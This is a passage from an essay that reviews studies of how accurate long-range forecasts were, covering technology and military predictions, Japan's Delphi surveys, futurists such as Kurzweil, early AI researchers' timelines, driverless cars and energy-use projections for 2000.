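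Mullins concluded that long-term forecasts are equally likely to put an event too early or too late, and this is right for the events that happened. On average, those 236 events came about a year before their predicted dates. But that average excludes the 187 events that had not happened, because their timing errors can't be calculated. All of those will be late if they happen at all. If half of the 84 mistimed events came early, then about five in six misses were events that came too late or had not happened.

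Five in six is probably somewhat too high as a measure of overpredicted change, because some of the forecasts said that things would stay the same, for instance that most of the world's population would still be Asian in 2000. When such a forecast fails, the world has changed more than expected, but the forecast is still counted among the events that did not happen. Technology forecasts made up only 30% of the sample, and Mullins does not break down the timing errors by subject.

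Some of the events recorded as arriving earlier than forecast are suspect as well. One of the 1964 RAND forecasts was that soldiers would have a lightweight, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984. The graders decided that the bazooka fitted this description and dated the event to 1942, which made the forecast 42 years too pessimistic. The RAND experts very likely meant something else. Mullins dropped this case and eleven other extreme errors. Nine of the twelve were early arrivals, and in five the event had supposedly happened before anyone forecast it. Milder misreadings of the same kind may well remain in the data, and they would make forecasters seem to expect change later than they did.

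The forecasters' confidence is harder to determine. Mullins treated "will", "should", "likely" and "probably" as claims that something would happen, and excluded forecasts that used "may" or "could". Of the remaining forecasts, 56% had come true by 2018, on time or not. The bias could therefore range from +4 percentage points, if the forecasters were 60% sure on average, to +34, if they were 90% sure.

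A later sample casts doubt on the popular conclusion that experts are best at predicting whether something will occur, while extrapolating from data is best for predicting when. Fye and colleagues drew that conclusion after finding that expert forecasts had the most events that eventually happened. In Mullins's later sample, 19 of 58 expert forecasts had come true, compared with 52 of 78 forecasts extrapolated from numerical trends. Nearly all of those expert forecasts come from the RAND study, so the low rate may reflect RAND's 1964 panel more than experts in general, but it still makes the earlier result look less like a general rule.

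### Military technology for 2020

The most favorable record belongs to forecasts of ground warfare. Kott and Perconti, both of the US Army Research Laboratory, collected five sources from 1991 to 2000 that described the weapons of about 2020, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. They extracted 81 statements, such as "A tank munition will be laser-guided". Ten senior Army scientists graded the statements in their own fields, with partial credit allowed, and each statement got at least four opinions. Where the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti settled on a grade, giving extra weight to whoever knew the field best, and the average grade was 0.76.

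The test was whether the technology existed. A statement earned full marks if some country had a system that had passed its tests, if somebody had put one on sale, or if an army was using one even experimentally. Kott and Perconti reasonably wanted to grade predictions about technology separately from predictions about war, since armies often wait for a war before buying new weapons in quantity. But this test is much easier to pass than one requiring widespread use, and a statement lost no marks if the technology arrived early. Some statements were also easy to get right, including "Computers will be widely used on the battlefield".

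Other features of the study worked against the forecasters. Kott and Perconti published two years before the deadline, so any system that passed its tests in 2019 or 2020 came too late to count. They also removed the forecasters' caveats, so a sentence saying that a technology might be available by 2020 if research went well became a statement that it would be. Michael O'Hanlon's book supplied 33 of the statements, more than any other source, and he had discussed their uncertainty at length.

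Without the caveats, nobody can tell whether the forecasters were too sure of these technologies or not sure enough. A few of the statements predicted that something would not happen, for example that laser weapons would not be available on vehicles or aircraft and that tanks would be no lighter than in the 1990s. If any of these predictions was wrong, the forecaster had expected too little change.

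Kott and Perconti also found that 89% of the statements pointed to a line of research that was still promising and well funded. This standard is too lenient to be useful, since it would count a 1960 forecast of commercial fusion power by 1990 as a success. Kott and Perconti did not count developments that the forecasts missed. They call this a profound limitation, because an army that fails to foresee an enemy's new weapon is in as much trouble as one that bets on a weapon that never arrives.

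### Panels of experts in Japan

Japan has the longest series of technology forecasts by a single government. About every five years since 1971, officials have sent experts a list of possible developments and asked when each would be realised. Under the *Delphi method*, the experts answer, see a summary of everyone's answers, and answer again, which tends to bring their opinions closer together. The middle answer becomes the forecast. The first survey covered 644 topics and the fifth, in 1992, covered 1,149.

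In *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, Yokoo (2011) reviewed the first five surveys for the institute that runs them. Around 70% of the topics had come true, but that figure depends heavily on counting those that had come true only in part. The Institute for Future Engineering (2011) studied the surveys' realisation rates about twenty years after each survey, separating full from partial realisation.

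| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

If the experts' dates were good median estimates, about half of the topics should have come true by their predicted year, and a little more than half some time later. Most topics had predicted dates 15 to 20 years ahead, so a majority had come due by the time of these checks. If only full successes count, the experts badly overpredicted change in every survey. If partial successes also count, more topics came true than good median estimates would require, and the experts arguably expected too little change. The verdict therefore depends on what "partly" means. In a later check, it covered topics where only some of several named items had happened, and topics with unclear wording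 that had come about to some degree.

That later check, by the Institute for Future Engineering (2023), covered 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys and again found about 70% fully or partly realised. It was slightly tougher than a check of a fresh sample because it included 147 topics from the fifth survey that earlier graders had already marked as failures. A check of the first survey by Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) found that 64% of topics had come true at least in part, but it covered only 530 of the 644 topics. It apparently included topics with predicted dates after 1991 only if they had already come true, which pushes the rate up.

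The fall in full successes from 28% to 10% could equally mean that Japan's experts got worse or that the questions changed. Yokoo notes that later surveys added more topics in basic science. Social obstacles and lack of demand accounted for a relatively large share of the failures in the first two surveys, while technical difficulty accounted for a growing share later.

None of these checks compared predicted years with actual ones, because graders often could not say exactly when a thing had been realised. Yokoo reports that more of the partial successes become full ones as the years pass, but the 30% that had failed stay failed. Those topics had turned out to be impossible to achieve within a few decades or had become pointless, rather than just running late.

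A technology forecast can fail without overpredicting change, because a different technology may take over. This caused about 30% of the failures in the fourth and fifth surveys. In 1992, for example, experts expected an international ISDN network, a digital telephone system, to reach almost every country by 2004. It never did because a better technology came along, but communications changed at least as much as the experts had expected.

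Forecasts on individual topics were wrong in both directions. Each survey that asked about preventing cancer from spreading through the body gave a later date than the one before. In the sixth survey, experts forecast that scientists would clone livestock from body cells in 2015, but scientists announced Dolly the sheep in February 1997, just after the experts had answered. Yokoo blames the method for this miss, because the median answer hides the few people who expect a breakthrough.

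In 1981, a panel that Parente and Anderson-Parente studied judged that nine developments in mental health care would happen and nine others would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 judgments (72%) were right, but the sample is tiny, and coin tosses would do at least as well about one time in twenty. TechCast, an online project that relies on volunteer experts, according to the National Academies, forecasts when technologies will reach 30% adoption in industrial countries. Kott and Perconti cite the project's own validation studies, which put the typical error at "+3/-1 years" for ten-year forecasts. If the plus sign means that technologies reached that level later than forecast, this is mild overprediction. Such a small error would be impressive because 30% adoption is a much stricter target than the existence of a prototype, but the validations seem to have relied on expert opinion to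 decide when a technology had reached 30%.

### Computers against everything else

Forecasts about computing were more accurate than others in nearly all of these records. Albright's judges marked about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on computers and communication as correct, and no more than half in any of the other eight fields. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robotics were more accurate than the rest, but could not explain why. In Japan, information and communications had a high rate of full successes, while transport and energy had low ones. The military forecasts that Kott and Perconti scored averaged 0.87 for technologies that gather, process or attack information, against 0.65 for those with physical effects. Scores ranged from 0.95 for sensors to 0.50 for weapons that fire at visible targets.

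The military gap between information and physical statements changes fairly little with the definition of success. If success means at least half marks, 36 of the 38 information statements and 30 of the 43 physical ones succeeded, a gap of 25 percentage points. If it means more than half marks, 32 and 27 succeeded, and the gap is 21 points. Kott and Perconti calculated that a gap this size would rarely arise by chance, but their test treats the statements as fully independent, and many describe the same few things, such as drones passing pictures to a network.

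Albright's explanation is that by 1967 computers and communications equipment had already been getting steadily better and cheaper for some time, so a forecaster could follow the trend and ask what it would make possible. There was no such trend for human hibernation. This explanation fits the data, but forecasts about information may also do better because they tend to be easier to satisfy. Any technology that does the job can fulfill "Target information will be rapidly disseminated between platforms," while "A vehicle will be powered by hydrogen-fuel cell" requires a particular one. Similarly, the Japanese surveys from 1971 onward described booking travel and consulting distant databases over a network, which could come true without anyone having foreseen the internet.

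The heavy overprediction in the old lists is mostly in physical technologies: vehicles, weapons, energy and medicine. The computing forecasts look reasonably good, because an 80% success rate is close to what "very likely" ought to mean. They may even have underpredicted change, because the lists leave out whatever the forecasters did not think of.

### Why the hit rates run from 14% to 76%

Put side by side, the studies turn out to have measured quite different things.

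| Study | Forecasts | What counted as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | Technology, more than ten years ahead | It happened within 30% of the horizon either side of the date | 14% |
| Mullins | Various subjects, ten years ahead or more | The same | 36% |
| Albright | Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations | Judges' average grade said it had come true by 2000 | About 45% |
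| Yokoo | Japan's first five surveys | Realised at least in part | About 70% |
| Kott and Perconti | Military technology for 2020 | It existed somewhere by the deadline, with partial credit | 76% |

Whether a forecast counts as correct can depend on the scoring rule. Suppose that in 1995 someone forecast powered exoskeletons for soldiers in 2020, that a working model passed its tests in 2008, and that no army ever bought more than a few. The forecast would be fully correct under Kott and Perconti's rule. It would fail the 30% rule, because 2008 is before the window opens in mid-2012, and it would fail TechCast's standard, which requires 30% adoption. A Japanese panel might well have rated it "partly realised". Under Mullins's guidelines, a forecast that flying cars would *exist* by 2010 counts as correct because someone had built one, but a forecast that they would be commonplace does not.

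Mullins's data give a rough idea of how much the timing rule matters. The same 423 forecasts score 36% if the event has to fall inside the window and 56% if it only has to have happened by 2018. Kott and Perconti's score for physical technologies, 0.65, is not far above that 56%, and the low bar for counting a technology as existing and the partial credit could easily account for the difference. Much of the rest of their lead comes from statements about information, which made up nearly half of their set. The 14% remains the outlier. The 30% rule alone cannot explain it, since Mullins got 37% for technology with the same rule, so the forecasts that Fye and colleagues collected must have been unusually poor, unusually hard, or both.

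The choice of forecasters also affects how much overprediction a study finds. For example, producers of cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells, and the journalists who quoted them named many dates by which it would be on sale or as cheap as ordinary meat. Most of those dates were too early. Companies that need investors and staff have a strong incentive to name early dates, while people who think a technology is hopeless or fifty years off seldom publish a date at all. Public predictions about a young technology therefore come mostly from optimists, and a study of them will find overprediction even if the average informed person at the time was about right.

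## Predictions by futurists and AI researchers

Public predictions come mostly from optimists, and people tend to remember the ones that came true or failed absurdly. Choosing the forecasters first and then grading everything they predicted is a fairer test. Several people have done this for well-known futurists, whose success rates ranged from 3% to nearly 50%.

### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

*The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), by Holden Karnofsky, reports a test of predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, three science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had a stake in the result. He had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and sceptics had replied that past thinkers were poor at predicting the future. He chose the writers by searching online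 for "the Big Three of science fiction" and taking the names that came up, and asked Arb Research, a small consultancy, to check their predictions.

Arb searched the three writers' essays, books and interviews but left out the fiction that made them famous. It collected 475 files, about a third of their nonfiction, and pulled out every prediction it could find with pattern-matching software and by hand. Contractors marked each prediction right, wrong or ambiguous, counting near misses as ambiguous. They also rated its difficulty from 1, for something already widely known, to 5, for something no existing trend pointed to. Most predictions had no date, so Arb generally gave them the average horizon of the same writer's dated ones. Karnofsky's tally covers predictions at least 30 years ahead.

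| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | Success rate without the ambiguous | Success rate with the ambiguous as failures | Success rate for technology alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 73% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 51% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 41% |

The last column covers predictions about what technology would be able to do, excluding ambiguous ones. The three writers' combined accuracy was 51% on these predictions, but only 35% on predictions about how technology would affect the economy or culture.

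Karnofsky called this record "fine". He thought Asimov's was impressive, because many of his correct predictions were detailed and far from obvious. He thought Clarke's was solid and Heinlein's was poor. He admitted he had no benchmark for this verdict and that others might reasonably read the same predictions differently. His strictest category kept only difficult predictions about technology with a definite date. Across all three writers, only 18 of these could be clearly judged right or wrong, which is too few to show much, and 11 were right.

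These success rates do not measure overprediction directly, partly because some of the correct predictions were that little would change. Asimov wrote in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. Heinlein predicted that nobody would have invented time travel, and Karnofsky noticed that many of Clarke's correct predictions amounted to saying that progress would be unexciting. Without such predictions the success rate would probably be lower. Some of the failed predictions did overestimate change. Asimov expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road, which never happened. Clarke's 1949 prediction that robot explorers would be "dotted all over Mars" by 1983 was both too early and too large. Two American landers had arrived by then, but the first rover came in 1997 and only a handful have followed.

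Karnofsky also chose not to have Arb estimate how sure the writers were. He wanted to know whether they could make interesting predictions that came true, and he considered overconfidence a separate failing. The size of the overprediction therefore depends on a guess about how sure they were, as with Kahn and Wiener's list. With a 44% success rate, the overprediction is about 6 percentage points if the writers were 50% sure of each prediction and 36 if they were 80% sure.

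The verdicts are open to argument. Around 1950 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. Arb marked this wrong because it took him to mean travel by large numbers of people, but one reader pointed out that Sputnik flew within the decade. Heinlein also expected one electronic "brain" to control all aircraft across a continent. Arb first marked that right, then changed it to ambiguous after the same reader objected. Arb offered to pay for such corrections, which makes its data more trustworthy than most.

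### Stricter grades for other futurists

Later in 2022 the software engineer Dan Luu published a much harsher assessment. Luu took the names on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, left out those who had made few checkable predictions, and found that all the rest had poor records. The inventor Ray Kurzweil scored 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% on the first half of his 1997 book *Visions*, and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%. For three others Luu found only a few predictions that had come due, and none of those was right. Most predictions by Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock*, and John Naisbitt, who wrote *Megatrends*, were too vague to grade.

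Grading rules explain part of the disagreement with Karnofsky. Luu counts near misses as misses, which alone lowers the combined score of the three science fiction writers from 44% to 37%, still far above 10%. Luu also excludes statements that something "may" happen, because no outcome could make them false, and predictions that an existing trend will grow somewhat stronger. Arb accepted both kinds. For example, it gave full marks to a prediction that the effects of waste and pollution would become more apparent with time. Excluding such easy successes lowers the rate further, but by an unknown amount, because nobody has regraded Arb's whole list under Luu's rules.

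The results also depend on which forecasters are studied. A list of famous futurists favours those who built careers on dramatic visions. The "Big Three" may make forecasters look too accurate, because readers could well have forgotten writers whose imagined futures soon looked ridiculous. Nobody on Wikipedia's list did well, so Luu picked better forecasters from memory and acknowledged that this could bias the comparison. One was Steve Yegge, a programmer who made nine predictions, mostly about software five to ten years ahead, and got about half right. Another was the economist Bryan Caplan, who had won all 23 of his settled public bets.

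Caplan's bets are close to a direct test of overprediction, because he usually waits for someone to make an extreme claim and then bets against it. His wins, mostly at even odds, suggest that people who publicly predict dramatic change are often wrong. They are much weaker evidence about forecasters in general, because he chooses whom to bet against. He has also been lucky, as when he bet in 2008 that no large country would leave the European Union before 1 January 2020, and the United Kingdom left on 31 January that year.

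Pessimists overpredicted change too. The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. When famine on that scale did not occur, he changed the text to "1970s and 1980s". Toffler predicted that trends in population, economic growth and travel speed would continue or accelerate, but Luu points out that several were about to slow down.

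The physicist Gerard O'Neill tried to learn from the errors of past futurists. He observed that most had overestimated social and political change and underestimated technological progress, particularly in spaceflight. In 1981 he therefore predicted great advances in spaceflight, including many space colonies by about 2010, but none exist. Correcting for the earlier errors made his forecasts worse because spaceflight was no longer advancing faster than people expected.

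### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) described life in 2009 and in 2019, which allows a comparison of his forecasts at two horizons. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, split the 2009 forecasts into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to grade them on a five-point scale from "true" to "false". Armstrong reported in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) that 42% of the grades were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. For a separate group of volunteers, the figures were 30% and 57%. Kurzweil's own count was 127 correct out of 147.

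Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with 105 statements about 2019 and 34 graders. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, 12% of the grades were true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false. The share graded true or weakly true fell from 42% for the ten-year forecasts to 24% for the twenty-year ones. Different people graded the two sets, and the later forecasts were bolder, so the longer horizon may not explain the whole fall. Still, Kurzweil very likely overpredicted. He gave no probabilities, but he wrote that one could chart technological progress "with remarkable precision". Even if he had been only 60% sure of the average statement about 2019, his expected success rate would have been 36 percentage points too high.

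Luu argues that 12% is too generous, because it is the share of all grades given and graders could skip statements. When Luu averaged the grades for each statement, only 3 of the 105 rounded to "true". This criticism goes too far, because 24 of the 34 graders graded every statement, so skipping cannot have distorted the total much, and averaging pulls any disputed statement toward the middle. If 28 people grade a statement as true and six as false, the average is 1.7 on a scale where 1 is true, which rounds to "weakly true". Luu's method also cuts the share of false statements from 52% to about 30%. Luu's criticism of the first exercise is stronger, because that exercise had only about three grades per statement, and Armstrong, who graded every one, was also the most favourable judge.

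How one divides a text into predictions also affects the score. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted this as two predictions. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, so the sentence scored 50% even though its only interesting claim was wrong. Graders considered Kurzweil's most accurate statement about 2019 to be that the human underclass would still be an issue. Luu's list had fewer such easy predictions because it came from Wikipedia's summary of Kurzweil's predictions, which probably favours the striking ones. Even so, Luu found that most of the correct predictions were dull, such as that no economic collapse would stop growth.

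Some of the failed forecasts came true later. A commenter on the first grading noted in 2020 that transcription, speech synthesis and everyday machine translation, all forecast for 2019, had become good only in the previous few years. Luu's list includes several technologies that Kurzweil expected before 2010: phones that translate between languages, machines that turn speech into text for deaf people, and answering machines that ask callers who they are and why they are calling. In 2022 Luu still described phone translation as good enough only to help a tourist get around. By 2026 ordinary smartphones do all three, roughly fifteen years later than Kurzweil predicted.

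Kurzweil's forecasts about hardware and the body have been less accurate. All five statements about 2019 that every grader marked as false concerned virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images projected into the eye and a "fully convincing" artificial sense of touch. Neither is in ordinary use in 2026. He also expected lattices of carbon nanotubes to be common in computers by 2019, but computers still run on silicon. In 2001 he predicted that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. By 2016 he had moved the date from about 2011 to 2029.

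Kurzweil predicted that most meetings and most teaching would take place remotely by 2019. This briefly came true in much of the world in 2020, but because of the pandemic, which had little to do with his model. Most people later returned to meeting and learning in person.

Admirers often say that Kurzweil was right but about ten years early. Armstrong proposed testing this by grading the 2019 list again in 2029, and once more in 2039 in case everything takes twice as long as Kurzweil expected. So far, neither a ten-year delay nor a doubled timescale fits the evidence well, since the software forecasts are mostly catching up while those about virtual reality and nanotubes are hardly closer to coming true. Lateness also matters by Kurzweil's own standard. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he says in his talks that he began studying rates of change because technology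 companies mostly fail through bad timing.

### Simon's predictions for 1967

AI researchers began making predictions with specific timeframes almost as soon as the field existed. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which launched the field, thought that a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance on problems such as language and abstraction in a single summer. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines that proposal as one of five case studies. The proposers knew as much about the subject as anyone, but they were far too optimistic.

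Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, made the best-known set of predictions in a November 1957 speech to operations researchers. The speech, which he published with his colleague Allen Newell, contained four predictions for the following ten years.

| Prediction for 1967 | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in May 1997 | 30 years late |
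| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s | About 29 years late |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon mistook a piece by David Cope's program for real Bach | About 30 years late, with no exact date |
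| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs or statements about them | Some theories of memory and problem-solving do | Has not happened |

The middle two dates are debatable. Computers helped prove the four-colour theorem in 1976, but mathematicians designed the proof and used the machine to check cases. EQP found its proof by itself, but people chose the problem, and mathematicians might not consider the result important. If the computer must also choose the theorem, the date would be in the 2020s. The date for music relies on the judgment of an audience rather than critics, and a computer had already composed a string quartet before Simon spoke.

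The forecasts were wrong under any reasonable choice of dates. The first three took about four times as long as Simon expected. The fourth failed for a different reason, because psychologists went on to do other things instead of expressing most of their theories as programs. Simon misjudged what people would want to do, much as the science fiction writers did in their social predictions.

The chess forecast also fits Albright's point that forecasters do better when they have a steady trend to follow. Chess programs had been improving steadily for years when Kurzweil predicted in 1990 that a computer would beat the best human player by 2000, and one did in 1997. Simon had no such trend in 1957, when programs could barely play a legal game.

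In 1965 Simon went further and wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. That deadline passed in 1985. As of 2026, machines do a great deal of intellectual work, but they cannot yet do most jobs that require manual work in untidy places.

### Minsky and Good

Marvin Minsky, who helped organise the Dartmouth workshop, wrote in 1967 that within a generation people would have substantially solved the problem of creating artificial intelligence. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being was three to eight years away. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him, so the 1967 sentence is better evidence of his views. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, his deadline fell in the 1990s, when no program could hold a sensible conversation.

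In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that it was "more probable than not" that people would build an *ultraintelligent machine* within the twentieth century. He meant a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Nobody had built one by late 2026, but Good claimed only better-than-even odds, so this single failure is weak evidence against his forecast.

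Whether these forecasts count as "never" or "late" depends on when they are graded. Graders in 1990 would have marked Simon's chess forecast as a failure, along with his claim that by 1985 machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Graders in 2026 would mark most of Simon's list as late, and might disagree about whether current AI systems already match Minsky's description. Mullins had the same difficulty in 2018 with the 44% of forecasts that had not yet come true, some of which still may.

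### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala analysed the largest collection of such forecasts, a database assembled by volunteers and staff at the Singularity Institute, an AI research group. It held 257 predictions about AI made from 1950 onward, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of the predictors put that date 15 to 25 years after they made the prediction.

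Predicting AI in fifteen to twenty-five years looks like a habit. That is soon enough to interest an audience and far enough away that nobody will hold the speaker to it. If people in 1965, 1985 and 2005 all chose the same distance, the predicted date moved with the calendar and cannot have reflected much knowledge about AI. However, nearly two-thirds of the predictors chose some other distance, and those who spoke around 2010 are only now reaching their dates, so nobody can yet say that they were wrong.

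Using the collection as evidence of overprediction has a less obvious problem. Until human-level AI exists, only forecasts whose dates have passed can be checked, and all of those were too early. Forecasts that named later dates are still open. The forecasts that could be checked in 2012 would therefore all have been overpredictions, even if half of the predictors had been too pessimistic. Metaculus's "when" questions have the reverse problem, because the first to resolve are those whose events came early. The whole collection cannot be graded fairly until human-level AI arrives or the later dates have passed.

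The analysis also contained a mistake. Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts and non-experts had given much the same dates, which suggests that working on AI gives no special insight into when it will succeed. In 2016 AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, noticed that the database did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had relied on a column that described how each person arrived at the prediction, with "expert authority" as one of its entries, so an expert who had built a model would have been counted as a non-expert. They agreed that they had misread the column. The finding about 15 to 25 years does not depend on that column.

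In a separate 2016 study for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the dated forecasts he looked at came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, or people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Members of such groups read and repeat one another, so 95 forecasts represent far fewer than 95 independent opinions.

He also concluded that early optimism was at its height from 1956 to about 1973, and that later accounts often exaggerate how common it was even then. After 1973 few experts expected human-level AI in the medium term, partly because they had seen the first predictions fail. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about *expert systems*, programs that applied a specialist's rules to a narrow task and that companies hoped to sell. The famous failures are therefore good evidence that several leading founders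 of the field expected too much, but they are weak evidence that AI researchers as a whole kept doing so for decades. Systematic surveys, which have been frequent only since 2016, are a better guide to what most researchers think.

### Driverless cars

Carmakers and technology companies also made dated predictions in the 2010s, with much shorter horizons. In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within about five years. Google's car project, now Waymo, opened driverless rides to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, about three years late. In 2016 Ford promised large numbers of driverless cars without steering wheels for ride services by 2021. It never built them, and the company developing the technology for it closed in 2022. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road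 the following year. According to *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), all of Tesla's taxis still had a human driver sitting inside or following in another car in July 2026.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who taught at MIT and co-founded iRobot, published a table of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and human spaceflight on 1 January 2018, mainly to counter what he considered hype. He promised to grade them every year until 2050, a longer commitment than most forecasters have made. He predicted that some things would happen "by" a certain year, that many more would happen "no earlier than" a certain year, and that a few would not happen in his lifetime, which he defined as before 2050.

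A "no earlier than" prediction on the scorecard fails only if the event comes too soon, so it counts as accurate even if the event comes fifty years later or never. Brooks predicted in 2018 that electric cars would reach 30% of US car sales no earlier than 2027. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5%. He correctly counts the prediction as accurate but concedes that 2027 was probably "wildly optimistic". He says much the same about his dates for people on Mars, which are no earlier than 2032 for a first landing that uses supplies sent ahead and no earlier than 2036 for a permanent colony.

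The "by" predictions can show overprediction, and those about spaceflight had mixed results. Brooks correctly predicted that a private company would launch people on a suborbital flight by the end of 2018 and that an American rocket would carry people into orbit by 2021. He expected a second company to carry people into orbit by 2022, but Boeing did so only in 2024. He also expected paying customers to be flying to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026. Neither of the two companies in that business is now flying anyone, since one is building new vehicles and the other has paused for two years to work on reaching the Moon. Both failed predictions overestimated change, although many readers had taken Brooks for a pessimist. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that he was "a little too optimistic" across the whole set.

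Brooks's record on driverless taxis is harder to grade, and he may have been too pessimistic. In 2018 he predicted that a service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points in a major US city would come no earlier than 2032. Since 2024 anyone in San Francisco has been able to order a Waymo to more or less any address in the area it serves. Brooks replies that this is not what companies had promised. Waymo's cars can call on remote staff, who may tell them to ignore a traffic light that has lost power, and the company pays gig workers to shut doors that passengers leave open. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars requested remote help at dark traffic lights that they blocked junctions. Brooks has a separate label, "hemming and hawing", for things that look like what people expected but rely on hidden human help.

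The point about remote staff is fair as engineering, and it matters for whether the business can make money. But it is an awkward way to grade forecasts, because Brooks added the label years after making the predictions, and it protects him in exactly the cases where he might have been too pessimistic. He has since relaxed his standard for another prediction, that fifty large US cities would have driverless taxis no earlier than 2028. In July 2026 he agreed to count services like Waymo's. By that standard, his 2032 prediction was about eight years too late.

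The fifty-city prediction is very likely to hold. Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and aimed for ten in 2026, so it would need to grow fivefold in 2027 to reach fifty. But Brooks has already marked the prediction as accurate, and he has also given early verdicts on six others dated from 2026 to 2028, including the one on flights to the edge of space that he got wrong. Most of these verdicts look safe, but they are still forecasts because he made them before the deadlines.

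The "late" and "never" verdicts for driverless cars also depend on how the term is defined. Brooks recalls that a self-driving car originally meant a family car that took its owner anywhere with no driver, either on board or remote. Nobody sells such a car, but some cities have a taxi service that people now call self-driving. A forecast of that service by 2020 was a few years early, while a forecast of the family car by then has still not come true.

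Brooks's predictions about AI raise a similar problem. He expected the "next big thing" beyond deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) to emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts this prediction as correct because of large language models, though he admits he had no idea what the next big thing would be. But large language models are themselves deep neural networks, as he explains in the same scorecard. It would be at least as reasonable to say that deep learning kept advancing when he expected something else to replace it.

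He was more clearly surprised by SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. It had flown 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times by the start of 2026, a growth rate of 38% a year that he says he did not foresee. His table contained nothing about the rocket, so the surprise did not count against him.

Readers have also challenged Brooks's newer forecasts, which cover the ten years to 2036. He doubts that general-purpose quantum computers will improve much in that time, noting that the largest number one had factored by late 2024 had only 35 binary digits. He calculates that, at the rate of progress since 2001, it could take another 500 years to break the encryption that protects online commerce. In *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a Hacker News discussion of his January update, one commenter replied that this is the wrong thing to measure, because engineers are still working on correcting the machines'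 errors and the size of the numbers factored will not change much until they have finished. If the commenter is right, Brooks has extrapolated a trend that is about to change, as Toffler did, but has predicted too little change rather than too much.

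## Projections of cost, demand and deployment

Numerical forecasts can be checked without arguing over definitions, such as what counts as a driverless taxi. A forecast that a country will use 200 units of energy is too high by a factor of two if it uses only 100. Energy has one of the best records of such forecasts, because power stations take years to build and last for decades, so governments have long published estimates for twenty or thirty years ahead. Those estimates have had large errors in both directions.

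### Energy use in 2000

Many forecasters in the 1960s and 1970s made projections for the year 2000. *What Can History Teach Us* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) compared forecasts of American energy use in that year with actual use of 103 exajoules (EJ, a billion billion joules). The US Department of Energy had collected dozens of these forecasts in the 1970s, and actual use was at the very bottom of their range. The table also gives a French forecast of electricity use, from figures published by Global Chance, a French association of energy experts, and two forecasts of nuclear capacity in gigawatts (GW).

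| Forecast for 2000 | Year made | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast divided by outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US energy use, Resources for the Future | 1963 | 141 EJ | 103 EJ | 1.4 |
| US energy use, last official forecast before the oil embargo | 1972 | 201 EJ | 103 EJ | 2.0 |
| US energy use, official revision | 1975 | 172 EJ | 103 EJ | 1.7 |
| US energy use, Hudson and Jorgenson | 1979 | 168 EJ | 103 EJ | 1.6 |
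| French electricity use, official forecast | 1973 | 750 TWh | 430 TWh | 1.7 |
| US nuclear capacity, Atomic Energy Commission | 1974 | 850–1,400 GW | about 100 GW | 9–14 |
| World nuclear capacity, International Atomic Energy Agency | 1975 | 3,600 GW | about 350 GW | 10 |

Officials forecasting energy use in 1972 assumed it would keep growing by 3.6% a year, about as fast as in the previous two decades. That rate implies a starting level of about 73 EJ. They expected a rise of roughly 128 EJ, but the actual rise was about 30 EJ. Their forecast missed by about 98 EJ, compared with about 30 EJ for a forecast of no change.

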